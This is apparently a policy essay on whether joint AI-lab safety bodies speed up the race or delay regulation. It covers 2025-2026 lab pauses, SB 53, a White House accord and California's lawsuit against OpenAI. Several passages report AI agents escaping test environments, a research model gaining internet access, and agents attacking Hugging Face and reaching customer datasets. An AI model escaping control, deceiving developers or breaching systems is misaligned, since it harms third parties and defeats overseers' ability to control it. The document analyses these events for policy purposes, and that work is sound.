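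### Which subjects help a competitor least?

Some areas of safety research are less likely than others to speed up development or expose secrets. Bucknall and colleagues compared four of them.

| Area | Could it speed up development? | What could it reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Usually not, if it only confirms claims that a developer has already made | Details of hardware and security in data centres |
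| Protocols, such as common rules for reporting incidents | Very little, because they mostly record what everyone already knows | Little, unless they cover sensitive subjects in detail |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computing centres and software | Possibly, because developers can also use it for capability research | Details of the systems it builds on |
| Evaluations | Little directly, but ways of drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it | Dangerous knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks |

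Sharing evaluations is riskier than it seems because they can help developers build more capable models. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Evaluators need such techniques to find out what a model can do at its best, but developers can also use them to improve their products. Developers can also train their models to pass a hard test once it is shared.

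Bucknall and colleagues wrote about rival states, whose governments mainly worry about national security. Labs also worry about customers and trade secrets. American labs can buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may have less to hide from each other about infrastructure than the United States has from China. But they have more to lose from revealing a training method.

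The Frontier Model Forum mostly works on protocols and evaluations, which limits how much it can speed up the race. The history of training with human feedback suggests that alignment methods are more likely than protocols and evaluations to improve performance, but they are not among the Forum's four areas.

Labs could also share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain between rival states in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a bargain can sometimes last without outside enforcement, because both sides lose something if it ends. A leading lab could offer its best safeguards to competitors that agree not to build a particular kind of dangerous model. The Forum's members don't ask for such a promise when they exchange information, and it could run into the antitrust limits on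 agreed pauses.

### What the labs did in 2025 and 2026

Support for slowing down grew during 2026 among lab employees as well as their leaders. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

OpenAI paused part of its work twice. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company was stopping some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut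 off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The pauses gave OpenAI time to fix specific problems, but they lasted less than four weeks in total. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place at the frontier because of them. By mid-November, the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks. This is mildly encouraging, since a lab can apparently stop for a week or two without losing the race.

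The race as a whole did not slow. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's call for slower progress. Nine days later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's own data that the errors the company's models made in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

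Frequent releases don't always mean greater danger, because some new models are mainly cheaper versions of older ones. But METR measured the underlying rate of improvement, which rose sharply in the same year that the labs' leaders called for restraint.

We know much less about what the labs spend on safety. None of the leading labs appears to publish a total that outsiders could compare from year to year, so Gan had to assume that labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety research. Announcements are not enough, because labs may not follow through. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received it.

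Joint bodies deserve some credit for finding faults, such as the jailbreaks that OpenAI discovered in Anthropic's models, but not for either of OpenAI's pauses. The company acted alone, and the September pause followed an incident in its own research. That pause began eight days after Amodei's public appeal, so the appeal may have made the pause easier to justify, but there is no sign that the Forum or any other joint body asked for it.

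There is equally little reason to think joint bodies caused the acceleration. Labs have far more computing power than before and increasingly use AI to do their research, which could be enough to explain the faster progress. The joint programmes are also very small compared with the labs' own research. The work on human feedback is the only clear case in which safety research by rival labs greatly sped up the race, and it began before any of today's joint bodies existed.

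The Forum's work against distillation may have slowed some developers, because it makes American models harder for Chinese labs to copy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead over the runner-up lets the leader be more careful. But the leading American labs are so close to each other that keeping Chinese labs further behind would not give any American lab much room to slow down.

### If the labs would race anyway

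Supporters of pooling can reply that the labs will race just as fast whether or not they share safety methods. If so, halving the risk at a given speed halves the total risk, and refusing to share would only leave everyone with worse safeguards. This argument is strongest where something other than safety, such as the supply of chips, sets the pace. It also applies to labs outside the consortium, which may use its published methods without having planned their schedules around them.

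The argument is weaker where a lab's own rules let it release a model with dangerous capabilities once its safeguards are good enough, as the frontier AI frameworks typically do. A better safeguard from the consortium would then bring the release forward. This does no harm if the safeguard works as well as the lab believes. If the lab has overestimated it, customers get a dangerous model earlier than they would have without the joint research.

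A consortium could find out how often this happens by asking members to record how long they test each model and how many known problems remain at launch, before and after they adopt a shared method. If testing times fell while the number of problems stayed the same, the labs would have used the improvement to move faster.

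## Do joint safety bodies delay regulation?

Joint bodies can also lead governments to demand less of the labs, because a lawmaker who thinks the companies are already dealing with the danger has less reason to pass a law. California, New York and the European Union have nevertheless made some of the labs' voluntary practices compulsory. The American federal government and Britain still rely mainly on the labs' promises, although political opposition and the hope of economic growth may explain that better than the labs' joint work does.

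### Just enough restraint

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can prevent a law by restraining themselves first. To get a law passed, people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. The companies voluntarily take just enough precautions that the extra protection from a law would not be worth the effort and expense of a campaign.

A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows how this works. Suppose a strict law would give the public protection worth B = 100. A campaign for it would cost K and succeed with probability p. The companies' voluntary precautions are worth v, and they stay in place if the campaign fails. A campaign would then gain the public p(B − v) on average. People stop campaigning once that gain is no more than K, so the companies only need to offer

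v = B − K/p

| Cost of a campaign | Chance of success | Precautions the companies must offer | Public's gain from campaigning if they offered none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The public does at least as well here as it would by campaigning, and the companies avoid the stricter law. But how much the companies restrain themselves depends heavily on the threat of a campaign. When the campaign's chance of success falls from 50% to 40%, they no longer need to do anything.

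Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence from the chemical industry that the threat of regulation can lead companies to restrain themselves. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat increased.

The public loses when it overestimates the value of companies' voluntary precautions. If the precautions seem worth 60 but are worth 15, people give up a campaign that would have gained them 60. This is legitimacy cover, and the tobacco companies' research committee is the clearest example. The public also loses if officials would have passed the law without a campaign, because it gets precautions worth 60 instead of a law worth 100. Companies can also withdraw voluntary precautions after the campaigners have disbanded, and the campaigners would then have to organise again.

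A joint body makes it easier for companies to head off a law. One lab's restraint helps protect every lab from regulation, so each lab has a reason to leave the restraint to others. If the labs share the burden, they can offer more restraint, which may lead to better precautions, a weaker law, or both.

Companies also have other reasons to act voluntarily. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions that cutting pollution may also cut costs. Innes and Sam (2008) listed several more motives, including avoiding lawsuits, attracting fewer inspections, and encouraging tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. The last motive would lead a company to seek regulation rather than head it off, so a lab that asks for regulation isn't necessarily putting safety first.

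### What the labs said together and did apart

In July 2023, the month the Frontier Model Forum began, seven companies made safety commitments to the White House. They were Inflection and the six firms that now belong to the Forum. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those already available. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks.

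The labs agreed much less about legislation. The Forum, which has a policy against lobbying, appears to have taken no side on the main bills, while its members took very different positions.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Asked for other compliance routes to count | No endorsement | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
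| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Had already asked Washington to override state rules | Lobbied for it, according to the Financial Times | Lobbied for it, according to the Financial Times |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a disaster. OpenAI told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic objected to letting the state sue over weak precautions before any harm had occurred, and the legislature narrowed that power.

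Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not argue that the companies' voluntary work made a law unnecessary, so there is little reason to blame the Forum for the veto. Separate lobbying by the Forum's members probably mattered more.

OpenAI's proposal to the White House in March 2025 is much closer to what Maxwell and colleagues described. The company suggested a voluntary partnership between AI developers and the federal government that would give developers relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Two months later the House of Representatives passed the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety law to replace them. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

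The *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) revives the idea. It proposes to override state AI laws without creating any new regulator, according to its entry in the AGORA database. The proposal had not become law when AGORA collected the text in July.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the result and asked for a federal law. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already made the bill's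 sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target in a congressional race.

In Europe, the code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with duties already in the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta is still bound by the act, under which the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

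The companies' political spending is large compared with the Forum's budget. In federal disclosures for 2024, Meta reported spending more than $24 million on lobbying, about eight times the Forum's latest annual revenue. OpenAI reported $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, and Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. They also don't show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

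### How a company policy became law

Supporters of voluntary work make a strong case that it doesn't delay regulation, because legislators can't easily write rules for a technology that nobody has learned to manage, and the labs' own policies gave them something to copy. The history of one provision, the capability threshold, supports their case.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of danger, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. When a model reached a new level, for instance by giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards. If they weren't ready, it promised to pause.

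Each company that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 similarly agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to explain what it would do when a model reached one. By then several labs had working examples to follow.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto, made much of this compulsory from January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

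Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would require competitors to maintain practices that the leading labs already followed. This helps because a lab can no longer quietly abandon its framework when a rival pulls ahead. The voluntary policies also made the law easier to pass, since companies already following them could hardly call it unworkable.

But California's law did not include Anthropic's promise to pause. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise in February 2026, when the company argued that pausing alone would do little good if its competitors carried on.

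SB 53 is also weaker than SB 1047, which would have required developers to hold back unreasonably dangerous models. Because SB 1047 was vetoed, California regulated about a year later and without much of that bill's substance. Much of SB 53's text came from the labs' policies, which may also have encouraged legislators to settle for what the labs were already doing.

A federal example gives less support to either side. In October 2023, three months after the companies made their promises to the White House, President Biden issued an executive order that, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, required companies to notify the government before training models with significantly more computing power than GPT-4. The promises did not prevent compulsory rules, and they may not have caused them either, since the administration was already preparing the order when it announced the promises. President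 Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before Congress had turned any of it into law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which both belong to the Forum, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies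 also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The accord creates no legal duties, though this design would be sensible for a law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but set no date or condition for doing so.

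Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. If Congress also decides the job is done, the accord could delay a law, even though Amodei signed it hoping for one.

In the days before the signing, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, as Stan reported. In the same week, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Sam Altman then told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. The pressure for binding rules was therefore considerable, but most of it came from outside the American government.

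The accord had no deadlines until December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December; by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

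These dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by New Year. But the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, and a company could meet every deadline without changing how it trains or releases models.

The accord probably did not directly replace a stricter rule, since the draft executive order for a federally supervised standards body had already stalled. A model in Lyon (2000), *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, fits this case better than the idea that companies headed off a law. Most economists had treated voluntary agreements with governments as a low-cost way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition has made a stronger one impossible. On that reading, the only alternative to the accord in September was no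 measure at all.

### California goes to court

The accord did not stop California from acting. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, the day after the signing (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). He sued the company on 16 November.

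The case relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

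If these allegations hold up, they show that voluntary promises can strengthen regulation without a new statute. If a company advertises precautions it doesn't take, the state has a deception case against it. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less or word their promises more vaguely.

The lawsuit also shows how much voluntary disclosure can leave out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell, and the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details even under subpoena.

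SB 53 might not have closed this gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached five customer datasets and injured nobody, so whether the company had to report the attack could depend on the deception category.

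OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and said the company wanted to help advance safety standards for the whole industry. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models got out of their test environments, which supports his point about other labs. But if the problem is common across the industry, that is a reason to regulate all the labs, including OpenAI.

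The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each Californian the company had misled, one million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants the profits from any unlawful conduct and a binding order to change that conduct. The order could do more for safety than the fines because a judge could enforce it, which no joint body can do.

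### Did governments slow down?

Britain is the most likely case of delay. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The government's AI Security Institute depends on the labs' voluntary cooperation to test their models.

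The House of Commons committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect its access to models. But voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that a lab discloses its accidents, or that anything happens when the institute and the lab disagree about a risk. The ten gaps the committee listed include the lack of powers to demand access to a model, require labs to report incidents, control how labs use models internally, and stop a release.

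A government whose AI safety institute has no legal powers and relies on a good relationship with the labs may hesitate to legislate for fear of losing its access to them. This could happen without any threat from the labs, because the institute has something to lose from a quarrel even if Parliament as a whole would gain from a law.

Britain's delay has other explanations. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and ministers have also been reluctant to regulate before Washington does. Voluntary access made waiting more comfortable, but Britain might well have waited without it.

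In the EU, voluntary work had no visible effect on timing. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Forum existed. The labs' frameworks came early enough to shape the code of practice but too late to prevent the act. The Forum already existed when California first attempted a law. In the United States as a whole, the biggest change since 2023 was the election of a president who opposed new AI rules, and no joint body caused that.

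Where legislators already wanted a law, they passed one after the labs made promises, and the labs' experience saved them some work. A reluctant government could announce the promises instead of legislating. The comparison therefore suggests that a joint body is most likely to delay regulation when a government is undecided, as the American Congress may soon be if the incidents continue.

### Five tests

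A lab's motives are hard to prove, and it may want both safer models and fewer rules. Outsiders can learn more from what a joint body does when safety measures would cost its members money.

| Test | Sign of cover | Sign of lower risk | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | Members spend far more on lobbying than on joint safety work | The budget pays for serious experiments and is fixed for years | The Forum's annual revenue is $3 million |
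| Power to sanction | The worst penalty is losing membership | The body has punished one of its founders | No public case of a joint body punishing a lab |
| Publication of bad findings | Faults first come out through reporters, victims or subpoenas | The body publishes them first, with yearly totals | METR publishes criticism, but the Forum gives no totals for its exchange |
| Entry open to rivals | Founders choose whom to admit | Anyone who meets published criteria can join | The Forum has criteria, while only three labs are planning the new standards authority |
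| Support for binding rules | Members support only laws that describe what they already do | Members support laws that would force them to change | Anthropic backed SB 53, but most other labs did not |

Funding is the easiest of these tests for rich companies to pass. The Forum's members could increase its budget tenfold with little effect on their finances, so the public would learn little from the increase about whether they were willing to put safety before a launch. A low budget is more informative because it rules out some kinds of research altogether.

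Sanctions and bad findings are harder to fake, because a body that fines a founding member or publishes an embarrassing test result hurts its own funders. A body that reports no bad findings may have safe members or may not be looking, so outsiders also need to know how many tests it ran and how many faults came to light some other way. For example, OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents but admitted 80 or more to investigators.

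Open entry matters more for competition than for safety. A club of three labs could still reduce the risk from its members' models. But if it excluded a competitor that met its standards, that would be good evidence that it was protecting its members' business, which is what we would expect from Innes and Sam's point about raising rivals' costs.

Support for binding rules is also hard to interpret, because a lab can support a law that its rivals would find harder to obey. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is only moderate evidence of sincerity, since the company already had a safety framework and the law required little change. Its opposition to the ten-year ban on state AI rules is somewhat stronger evidence, because the ban would have freed Anthropic from those rules too. The strongest evidence would be a lab supporting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, such as a compulsory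 inspection just before its own next release.

The accord's deadlines will soon provide some evidence. When the six companies name their auditors, they could also publish who chose each auditor, what it may examine, and whether it can report a failure without the company's permission. A company that hired an auditor mainly for appearances would have good reason to keep those terms private.
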